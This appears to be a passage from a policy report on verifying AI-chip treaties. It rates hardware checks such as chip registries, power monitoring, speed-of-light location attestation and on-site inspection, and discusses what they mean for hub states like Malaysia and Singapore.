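Some checks don't depend much on the host's officials at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 of them by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's judgment of the published literature, so they are a guide and not a test result. Those most relevant to a host are:

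| Check | Rating | What a host would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Which chips are in the hall |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for a rough check | Which sites to ask about |
| Analysis of trade data | Usable now | Which shipments don't appear in any return |
| Registry of chips from the factory onwards | Near-term | Which serial numbers should be in the country |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term | Roughly where each chip is |
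| Counters in the chip that limit or report its use | Needs research | How much computing a cluster has done |
| Cryptographic proof of a training run | Needs research | What a cluster was used for |

A treaty that only requires declarations depends on checks of where the chips are and how many there are, all of which are either usable now or near-term. The *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* taxonomy concludes that the checks a treaty needs most are the least mature, but that applies to a treaty that limits training. The counters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a treaty that depended on them could not work properly before about 2032.

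Reports from chip makers would probably help hubs most. If Nvidia told the treaty body the serial number and delivery address of every chip it shipped to Malaysia, a computer could compare the list with Malaysia's register and find any chips missing from the register. Malaysia's government would no longer have to ask Washington who was buying. The reports would also expose a host state that left clusters out on purpose, because chip makers would send them directly to the treaty body. But the treaty body would lose track of any chip that a buyer resold or moved, unless the next owner had to report it too.

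The taxonomy found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. Power monitoring can also miss training runs large enough to regulate. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The run used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to need American and Chinese approval under the MIRI draft, but its average power was less than a sixth of the threshold for Ireland's new connection rules.

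Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 kilometers of the server. H100s already contain a secure component that could do the signing. The taxonomy cites an estimate that a system with a few dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run over several years.

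This method would quickly show that a chip declared in Johor was really in China. It could not easily show whether a chip was in Singapore or Johor, because their data centers are only a few tens of kilometers apart and ordinary network delay could explain a difference of a fraction of a millisecond. Singapore and Malaysia would still need customs records to divide the chips between their registers. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted the secret key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere, so the method needs better protection against tampering.

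They point out that inspectors can replace much of the missing technology if governments give them enough access. Inspectors could already count the chips in a hall and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This is more encouraging for the treaty than for a small authority, which would have to staff the visits. Cameras and seals are the best compromise available today. Under the staffing formula, halving visits would reduce the staff needed by only two or three people with 40 sites, but by 24 with 400.

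Experts disagree about how soon better hardware could arrive. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The taxonomy, however, quotes the designers' view that strong physical security could take several years. Host governments shouldn't plan on the earlier date, because an add-on that passes a laboratory test must also withstand an owner's attempts to break it.

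The owner might be a Gulf state. According to the taxonomy, a company would mostly try to get around the software, while a government with a specialized laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits. Altering thousands of chips this way would be extremely expensive, and inspectors might find the marks. The more serious risk is that a powerful state could tamper with a whole production run at the factory, but a hub that only imports chips could not do this.

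Hosts may object more on political than on technical grounds. Systems that let a foreign authority switch chips off would give chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over every data center that used those chips. A location check with no off switch is easier to accept. It may suit a Gulf government better than a written declaration, because it can confirm that a chip is in the country without revealing which building it is in.
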